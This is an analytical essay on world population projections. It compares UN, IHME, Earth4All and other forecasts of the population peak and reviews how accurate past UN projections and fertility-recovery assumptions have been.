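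Forecasts differ on when the population will peak largely because they differ on when world fertility will reach replacement level. It does so in 2026 according to Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick, in 2034 in IHME's forecast and in the late 2040s in the UN's. The population peaks 30 years later in the first two forecasts and more than 35 years later in the third, because momentum keeps it growing for about a generation.

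### Three sources of disagreement

Forecasters' peak dates differ mostly because they make different assumptions about the level of fertility in the 2020s, how fast it will fall in sub-Saharan Africa, and where it will settle in countries where it is already low. In those low-fertility countries, the UN and the Wittgenstein Centre expect a partial recovery, known as the fertility rebound.

Vollset and colleagues forecast 2.1 billion fewer people in 2100 than the UN's 2019 edition did. They attributed a third of the gap to faster fertility decline in sub-Saharan Africa and two thirds to lower fertility in countries below replacement level, especially India and China. Sub-Saharan Africa accounted for 702 million of the gap, South Asia for 584 million, and East and South-East Asia with Oceania for 447 million. The paper did not separately estimate the effect of different starting fertility levels.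 PRB found no consistent difference between the forecasters' starting levels in sub-Saharan Africa.

Vollset and colleagues fitted the UN's rebound model to every country with below-replacement fertility, including ones the UN had left out, such as South Korea, Greece, Canada and Thailand. This gave a long-run level of 1.48 births per woman instead of about 1.75.

The UN has since closed part of the gap by lowering its long-run average fertility for low-fertility countries by 0.13, to 1.62. By IHME's rule, that cut removes about 0.7 billion people from the total for 2100, which is also how much the UN's figure fell between the 2019 and 2024 editions. The match is partly luck, since the UN also changed its estimates of current fertility, but it suggests that the assumed rebound in fertility accounted for much of the original disagreement.

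The comparison with Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick is different because their peak comes so early that a rebound in fertility late in the century hardly affects it. The UN projects about 9.8 billion people in 2056, 0.8 billion more than they do. If world fertility is now 2.1 instead of the UN's 2.23 or so, and stays 6% below the UN's path, there will be about 250 million fewer people by then, which is about 30% of the gap. The other 550 million must come from a steeper decline in fertility after 2026.

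A rough way to divide this remainder is to assume that births fall short of the UN's projection by the same percentage everywhere. Sub-Saharan Africa had 29% of the world's births in 2021, and its share is rising, so that share would average a little over a third until 2056.

| Comparison | Gap | Starting level | Sub-Saharan Africa | Other countries' later fertility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN (2019) and IHME (2020), population in 2100 | 2.1 billion | not counted | 33% | 67% |
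| UN (2024) and Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), population in 2056 | 0.8 billion | 30% | 25% | 45% |

The 30% is probably an upper estimate, because replacement level for the whole world is somewhat above 2.1. If Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick's claim means that world fertility is about 2.18, the starting level explains only about an eighth of the gap. In both comparisons, fertility outside sub-Saharan Africa over the coming decades matters most. The UN and Wittgenstein Centre projections for those countries depend on an expected recovery in fertility, while Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect little recovery.

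Africa could still move the peak in either direction. In PRB's comparison of the older editions, the UN projected 3.8 billion people in sub-Saharan Africa in 2100, IHME 3.1 billion and IIASA 2.6 billion. The UN and IHME projections for the region barely differed until about 2060, so Africa explains much more of their gap in 2100 than of the difference between their peak dates. IHME did not model whether very poor countries could feed such large populations. Its forecast has Niger growing from 21 million people in 2017 to 185 million in 2100, which Vollset and colleagues acknowledge may not be sustainable. Emigration or a faster fall in births could prevent that growth.

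### The lowest forecast

Women have fewer children as countries become richer, so Earth4All bases its projections on income per person, which it also uses as a proxy for schooling, contraception and other influences. In its main scenario, economic development continues much as it has for the past fifty years, and the population peaks around 2050. In its Giant Leap scenario, which assumes heavy investment in poor countries, the population peaks at about 8.5 billion.

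In *The imaginary world of Earth4All's low population projections*, O'Sullivan argues that both Earth4All scenarios are implausibly low. In the main one, annual births per thousand people in sub-Saharan Africa fall from about 35 to about 6 by 2100. In the Giant Leap, they fall to about 2. South Korea had about 4.5 in 2023, when its fertility rate was 0.72. Africa's population would then shrink by more than 2% a year, while China's would shrink by only 0.8%. O'Sullivan also objects that Earth4All sets a minimum birth rate without saying what it is, and that income does not predict how fast fertility falls.

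O'Sullivan thinks the UN's projections are too low as well, because the UN has repeatedly expected births in high-fertility countries to fall sooner than they did. She considers family planning programmes the main cause of falling birth rates. The trial in Burkina Faso is hard to reconcile with such a strong claim, but her case against Earth4All's numbers does not depend on that claim.

Because of population momentum, the world population would still reach about 9.5 billion by 2050 even if fertility had moved to replacement level in 2024. To peak at 8.6 billion instead, the world would need about 0.9 billion fewer births than the roughly 3.3 billion expected by then. Fertility would have to average about 1.6 births per woman from now on, compared with about 2.2 today. A peak just below 9 billion would require an average of about 1.85, which is much less extreme and close to what Fernández-Villaverde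 and Norrick expect.

The UN and the Wittgenstein Centre project that the population will pass 8.6 billion in the early 2030s. The lower version of Earth4All's forecast can therefore be clearly tested within about six years, long before anyone can tell whether the peak will come in the 2060s or the 2080s.

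## How past projections have turned out

The United Nations has published world projections since 1951, so demographers can compare many of them with what happened. Its projections of the world total have usually been close, but those for single countries, young children and the very old have often been far off.

### World totals

In 1958 the UN projected 6.28 billion people for the year 2000. The US National Research Council's *Beyond Six Billion* (2000) found this 3.6% too high, based on an estimate of 6.06 billion. UN forecasts from 1958 onwards were all too high for 2000, by 2.8% on average and by 7% in the worst case, the 1968 forecast.

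The UN has since raised its estimate for 2000 to about 6.17 billion. Against that figure, the 1958 forecast was less than 2% too high and the 1968 forecast about 5% too high. Hannah Ritchie's *The UN has made population projections for more than 50 years* (Our World in Data, 2023) compares editions since 1968 with UN estimates up to 2020, with similar results. Most were within 1–2%, and none was more than 5% out. Forecasts from the early 1950s often missed by more than 10%. They assumed too little growth and started from too few people, partly because nobody knew how many people lived in China. China's 1953 census led the UN to add about 100 million to its estimate.

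Some of the later accuracy came from errors that cancelled out. Keilman (1998), in *How Accurate Are the United Nations World Population Projections?*, compared 12 sets of forecasts from 1951 to 1988 with births and deaths up to 1990. On average, forecasters overestimated the world's birth rate by 2.0 per thousand people a year and its death rate by 2.2 per thousand, so the growth rate they forecast was nearly right. The 1958 forecast came close to the true population for 2000 because it put annual growth 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points too low until 1975, then about 0.25 points too high until 1990.

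Keilman's figures also show how errors build up. The average miss in the yearly growth rate was 0.13 percentage points in a forecast's first five years, 0.20 in the next five, then 0.24 and 0.31. If all four misses had the same sign, the world total after 20 years would be off by

5 × 0.13 + 5 × 0.20 + 5 × 0.24 + 5 × 0.31 = 4.4%

In practice some of them cancel, which is why Ritchie's errors are smaller.

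The longest check covers 45 years. In 1980 the UN projected about 8.2 billion people for 2025, almost exactly its present estimate. Its 1990 projection for the same year was 8.5 billion, 3% too high, and its 1998 projection was 7.8 billion, 5% too low. The 1998 projection was less accurate even though its analysts had 18 more years of data, so the accuracy of the 1980 projection was partly luck.

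### Countries and age groups

Forecasts for single countries are much less accurate. The National Research Council found an average error of 4.8% after five years, rising by about 2.5 percentage points every five years after that, to 17% after thirty. A few very bad forecasts raise the average, so the median is lower.

| Years ahead | World total | Average country | Median country |
|---|---|---|---|
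| 5 | 0.7% | 5% | 2% |
| 10 | 1.7% | 7% | 4% |
| 20 | 4.4% | 12% | 8% |
| 30 | 5% | 17% | 12% |
| 40–45 | 0–2% | – | – |
| 50 | no test yet | – | – |

The first three world figures are sums of Keilman's growth errors, calculated as if none of them cancelled out. The 30-year figure comes from the 1968 forecast, which was the worst over that period. The next row covers the 1958 and 1980 forecasts.

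Errors in country projections partly cancel when demographers add countries together. A 1972 World Bank forecast for 2000 was off by an average of 18% per country, ignoring direction, but by only 8% when overestimates and underestimates offset each other. Migration errors, which are large, cancel completely in the world total. Forecasters correctly predicted whether a country would have net immigration or net emigration only 60% of the time. Projections for the Middle East and North Africa were off by almost 25% after 25 years, partly because nobody foresaw how many workers would move to the oil states.

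Large countries are easier to forecast than small ones. After 20 years, the average error was 4% for countries with at least 100 million people and 19% for those with less than a million. Nigeria and the Democratic Republic of the Congo are now in the large group, but their data are poor, so their error may be larger than 4%.

Risks such as hunger and civil war depend on local growth, so the relevant error is the one in country projections. If the UN projects that a country's population will double in thirty years and the projection is off by 17%, the population would actually grow by about 66% or 134%. At an elasticity of 1, the risk would rise by the same percentage.

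Errors also differ by age. For large regions, forecasts of the number of people between about 15 and 64 have been within 2% of the actual figure, because most of those people were already alive when analysts made the forecast. In 15-year projections for Europe and Northern America, the UN expected 12% too many children under five and 12% too few people aged 80 or over, because birth rates fell faster and old people lived longer than its analysts assumed. But for China, the projections had too few children and too many old people.

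### Successive figures for 2050 and 2100

Nobody can check a projection for 2100 yet, but revisions to it show how much new data and methods change it. The table gives the central UN projection in billions. The figures from 2004 come from a separate long-range study.

| UN edition | People in 2050 | People in 2100 | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 8.9 | – | – |
| 2004 (long-range) | 8.9 | 9.1 | 9.2 in 2075 |
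| 2010 | 9.3 | 10.1 | after 2100 |
| 2013 | 9.6 | 10.9 | after 2100 |
| 2015 | 9.7 | 11.2 | after 2100 |
| 2017 | 9.8 | 11.2 | after 2100 |
| 2019 | 9.7 | 10.9 | about 2100 |
| 2022 | 9.7 | 10.4 | 2086 |
| 2024 | 9.7 | 10.2 | 2084 |

The projected population for 2100 rose by 2.1 billion in eleven years and then fell by 1 billion in nine. The projected peak moved from 2075 to beyond the end of the century, then back to the 2080s. Anyone who treated the latest edition as settled would have been wrong several times, because later editions revised the projections both up and down.

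The projection for world population in 2050 has been steadier and has hardly changed since 2015. Nearly all of its rise since 1998 came from Africa. Between the 1998 and 2024 editions, the projection for Africa in 2050 rose by about 0.7 billion, from roughly 1.8 billion to 2.5 billion, while the world total rose by a little under 0.8 billion.

Between the 2019 and 2024 editions, the UN cut its projection of world population in 2100, and China accounts for more than three fifths of the reduction. The projection for China fell from about 1.06 billion people to 0.63 billion.

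### From a 30% chance of a peak to 80%

In 2014 a team led by the UN demographer Patrick Gerland published probabilistic population projections in *Science*. According to Scientific American's *World Population Unlikely to Stop Growing This Century*, the team estimated an 80% chance that the population in 2100 would be between 9.6 and 12.3 billion and a 95% chance that it would be between 9 and 13.2 billion. The team also estimated a 70% chance that the population would grow throughout the century, which left about a 30% chance of a peak. In 2024 the United Nations estimated the chance of a peak at 80%.

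The projected range for the population in 2100 has held up so far. The current projection of 10.2 billion lies inside both of Gerland's intervals, and the revision of 0.7 billion is small compared with their width. The estimated odds of a peak have held up much less well, because they depend on whether the growth rate at the end of the century is just above or just below zero. The 2013 edition projected growth of about 0.1% a year in 2100, while the 2024 edition projects a decline of about 0.1% a year.

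Good forecasters also change their probabilities, so a change alone does not prove a mistake. If their probabilities are sound, events with an 80% chance happen 80% of the time. So if they first give a peak a 30% chance, the chance that they later raise it to 80% is at most 37.5%, because 80% of those cases would end in a peak, and 0.8 × 37.5% = 30%.

That limit covers a change at any point in the century, and a change within one decade should be much rarer. The UN's 95% interval for population in 2100 narrowed from 4.2 billion in 2014 to 3.5 billion in the 2022 edition, so the variance fell by roughly 30%. If the growth rate in 2100 follows a bell curve, well-calibrated odds would rise from 30% to 80% that quickly only about 1% of the time. If the true change was from 35% to 75%, the figure would be about 4%. The odds in 2014 were therefore probably too confident.

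The simulated growth rates for 2100 also seem too tightly clustered. Their central value is 0.1%, with a 30% chance of a rate below zero, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.2 percentage points. Keilman found that UN forecasts had missed the world's growth rate by 0.31 points on average after only 15 to 20 years. Some of those misses date from the 1950s, when data were poor, but the simulations run 86 years ahead.

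The UN attributes the change mainly to unexpectedly low fertility in some of the largest countries, particularly China, and to faster fertility declines in parts of sub-Saharan Africa. It also now assumes a smaller fertility recovery in low-fertility countries, a revision that the 2014 intervals could not allow for.

Other demographers disagreed with Gerland's team at the time. IIASA (2014) expected the population to peak at 9.4 billion around 2070 and fall to 9.0 billion by 2100. Its central forecast for 2100 was at the bottom of the UN's 95% interval, so the UN method implied about a 1 in 40 chance of a population that low or lower. When respected forecasters differ by that much, an interval from either group's model understates the uncertainty.

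*Dimensions of global population projections* reports that a 2001 article in *Nature* gave an 80–90% chance of a peak before 2100, much the same as the UN gives today. Its central projection was 9 billion people in 2070 and 8.4 billion in 2100, according to Scientific American's *World Population Will Soar Higher Than Predicted*, but the UN now expects 9 billion by the late 2030s. If the population does peak this century, the 2001 forecast will have been right about that but probably more than a billion people too low on the size of the peak.

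### Where forecasters misjudged fertility

South Korea had about 1.1 births per woman in 2006. The UN's model, fitted to data up to that year, projected a recovery, but the rate fell to 0.8 in 2021 and 0.7 in 2023. Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan also started below 1.2 and fell further. Ciganda and colleagues note that people in these places married later or not at all, as in much of Europe, but few of them had children outside marriage.

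The UN misjudged the level of fertility in China as well as the trend. The 2019 edition put fertility at about 1.7 births per woman in the early 2020s, but the 2024 edition estimated that it had already dropped to about 1.0 by 2023. The 2019 edition had probably also overestimated Chinese fertility in earlier years, which would explain part of the error.

Latin America's birth rates started to fall in the mid-1960s, and UN forecasts between 1950 and 1990 overestimated them by an average of 3.3 births per thousand people, the largest such error of any region. Analysts also underestimated how many young adults would emigrate. Fertility in the region has recently been lower than forecast again. The UN's 2019 projections gave Chile about 1.6 births per woman for the early 2020s, but the country recorded fewer than 1.2 in 2023.

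In sub-Saharan Africa, by contrast, the National Research Council found that 30-year population projections were too low. It also found that fertility forecasts were about right for the near future but somewhat low further ahead. Analysts overestimated life expectancy, by almost five years in 20-year projections, because they had not allowed for AIDS or for how slowly health services would grow. Without that error, the population projections would have been even lower.

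Fertility has recently fallen faster than the UN expected in Kenya, Niger, Nigeria, Uganda and Zambia, and more slowly in Ethiopia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. It has also fallen more slowly than expected in Pakistan, Afghanistan and Yemen.

Many of these misses occurred because forecasters expected fertility to approach a moderate level, near or a little below replacement, in countries where it did so later than expected or not at all. This made projections too high where fertility was very low and too low where it was high. The two errors offset each other in the world total, which is reassuring for 2050. They may no longer do so by 2100, because most countries will have finished their fertility declines and the only uncertainty will be where fertility settles.

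### Testing the recovery assumption

Ciganda and colleagues carried out the most direct test of the UN's fertility model. They trained a neural network, NeuralTFR, on fertility records from 230 countries and territories. For each place, the network uses twelve years of fertility rates to predict the next fifteen. Its inputs don't include schooling, incomes or the country's identity, and it has no built-in level to which fertility must return.

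The researchers trained the network three times, on data up to 1995, 2000 and 2006, and compared each fertility forecast with what happened in 144 countries and territories. They ran the UN's model on the same data. The median error was 8.4% for the network and 9.0% for the UN's model, a difference that may be due to chance. Extending each country's recent trend gave an error of 12.6%. The UN model's typical error was about 0.17 births per woman.

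The UN's model did worse where fertility was already low. For countries starting below 1.5 births per woman, its forecasts were 0.08 too high on average and 0.12 too high in the last five years, while the network's errors averaged close to zero. For countries between 1.5 and 2.1, nearly 20% of the results fell below the lower limit of the UN model's 80% interval, compared with the 10% expected from a sound interval. In the last five years of the forecasts, the interval contained only about 63% of the results.

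Both models underestimated fertility where it was at or above replacement level, the UN's by 0.09 births per woman and the network by 0.11. Fertility declines stalled more often than either model projected.

Among countries with below-replacement fertility, the rate usually fell over the next fifteen years in those that started above about 1.5 births per woman, and rose slightly on average in those that started below that level. The UN's model put the dividing line at 1.66, so it predicted small rises for many countries where fertility kept falling.

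Where fertility rose after falling below 1.5 births per woman, the rise mostly did not last. By 2006, fertility had been below that level in 55 countries and territories, including China, Japan, Russia and most of Europe. In 40 of them it later rose by at least 0.2 from its lowest point, but 32 of those 40 have since fallen back below 1.5. More than half of the 55 are now at or below the lowest level they had reached by 2006. Much of the earlier rise came when women stopped postponing births, which can raise the rate only once.

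This is strong evidence against a lasting recovery to 1.6 or more in most countries. It is weaker evidence about the very long run, because even the oldest of these cases cover only four to five decades. Some countries did recover temporarily. Fertility in Germany, Romania and Slovenia rose more than the network predicted, and the UN's model forecast those three countries better.

The UN's method did better in an earlier test. Raftery and colleagues fitted their model to data for 1950–1990, projected 159 countries to 2010, and found the projections reasonably accurate and the intervals about the right width. But many European fertility recoveries were near their peak in 2010, so the end date favored a model that predicts such recoveries.

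The new study has its own limits. It tested the standard version of the UN's model, not the published projections, which analysts adjust by hand. Countries also influence one another, so the 144 in the study provide less evidence than 144 independent cases would. Few of them had experienced very low fertility by 2006, and the network also wrongly predicted rises in the four East Asian cases.

Ciganda and colleagues then projected fertility to 2038 for 130 countries and territories and compared the results with the UN's 2024 edition and IHME's 2024 forecast. The averages are weighted by population.

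| Projection | Average births per woman | Countries below 1.5 | Countries below 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported for 2023 | 1.98 | 44 | 19 |
| NeuralTFR, 2038 | 1.76 | 58 | 12 |
| United Nations, 2038 | 1.81 | 42 | 11 |
| IHME, 2038 | 1.66 | 57 | 24 |

Like IHME's projections, the network's show very low fertility spreading, but like the UN's, they rarely show it becoming extremely low. The network's average fertility is 0.05 births per woman below the UN's, or about 3%. If that gap lasted and applied worldwide, population would peak several years earlier. IHME's gap of 0.15 would make the peak about fifteen years earlier. The recent record therefore supports a peak in the 2070s more than one in the 2060s. Ciganda and colleagues project a modest recovery where fertility is lowest, but they think their projection is more likely to be too high than too low, which would favour an earlier peak.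 Slower declines in high-fertility countries would favour a later one.

### Errors in the starting data

A projection also goes wrong if it starts from the wrong population. Nigeria's 1991 census counted 88 million people, 35 million fewer than expected, so every earlier projection for the country had started far too high. Estimates of the world's population have also been unreliable. UN yearbooks changed their figure for 1950 17 times between 1951 and 1996, raising it 13 times.

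In the forecasts that the National Research Council examined, estimates of a country's starting population were wrong by about 3% on average, and by about 2% in the later ones. These errors explain at least 60% of the differences in bias between countries in five-year projections, which people tend to trust more than longer ones, but only about 10% in thirty-year projections.

Some of the largest countries have old censuses. India last counted its people in 2011 and postponed its next census from 2021 to 2027. Data For India's *Population projections and their track record* warns that the gap between projections and reality will grow until there is a new count. Censuses also miss people. An independent check of Bangladesh's 2011 census found that it had missed about 4% of the population.

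A 2025 study by Josias Láng-Ritter and colleagues at Aalto University in Finland suggested a much larger undercount in the countryside. They compared global population maps with records of how many people were resettled for about 300 dams in 35 countries, and found that the maps undercounted the people in those places by 53–84%. Several demographers doubted that national totals could be that far off. The maps spread census totals over small squares of land, so they can put villagers in the wrong square without changing the national total. Resettlement records can also be too high, because families may receive compensation for each person listed. The study is therefore good evidence that the maps are inaccurate in rural areas, but weak evidence that population totals miss billions of people.

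In 2023, the UN and US Census Bureau estimates of world population differed by 0.8%, or about 66 million people. This agreement is reassuring, but the estimates use many of the same censuses, so they could share some errors.

Fertility estimates are a bigger worry. The National Research Council traced about half of the explained error in projected fertility to wrong estimates of its starting level, and found that forecasts were more accurate where there had been a recent survey. In many African countries, those surveys came from the Demographic and Health Surveys program, which US aid cuts interrupted in 2025.

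In Burkina Faso, fertility fell by about 0.15 births per woman a year between the last two surveys. If the next survey came five years late and the fall continued, fertility would drop by about 0.7 without anyone measuring it. The UN's model might project a fall of about 0.5 over that time, which would leave an error of 0.2, or roughly 6% of births. An error of that size in one country would hardly affect the world projection, but late surveys across the region would hide any fertility change shared by the countries where most future growth will occur.

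### How far to trust each figure

| Figure | UN projection (2024) | Range that past errors suggest | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| World population in 2035 | 8.9 billion | 8.7–9.1 billion | high |
| World population in 2050 | 9.7 billion | 9.2–10.1 billion | fairly high |
| Year of the peak | mid-2080s | 2060s to after 2100 | low |
| World population in 2100 | 10.2 billion | 7–12 billion | low |

The range for 2035 allows for an error of 2%, slightly more than Keilman's growth errors would produce in ten years. Most of the people who will be alive then have already been born. For a single country, the average error ten years ahead is about 7%, and forecasts for small countries or those with heavy migration can be much worse.

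The range for 2050 allows for a 5% error. The UN's 95% interval in its 2022 edition was narrower, at 9.4 to 10.0 billion, or about 3% either way. That is probably too narrow, because the 1968 forecast for 2000 and the 1998 forecast for 2025 both missed by about 5% over similar periods. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect a peak of 9.0 billion in 2056, which would make the UN's forecast 9–10% too high after 32 years. No UN forecast of world population since 1958 has been that wrong that far ahead, even measured against the lower estimate for 2000. The UN's record therefore makes their forecast unlikely, though fertility has never been this low in so many countries at once.

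The projected peak year is much less reliable. The mid-2080s is a reasonable central date, but the evidence on failed fertility recoveries makes an earlier peak more likely than a later one. A peak in the 2060s is possible, including IHME's date of 2064, but IHME published its first such forecast in 2020 and has no long record to check. A peak after 2100 would probably require fertility decline in Africa to stall again.

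For 2100, the range covers most of the 95% intervals from IHME and from the UN's 2022 projections. The direction of the UN's error is uncertain, since the UN has revised its figure both up and down by at least a billion since 2004. The central projection of 10.2 billion is useful as a middle case for planning, but a difference of a billion between two forecasts for 2100 is little evidence of which forecaster is better.
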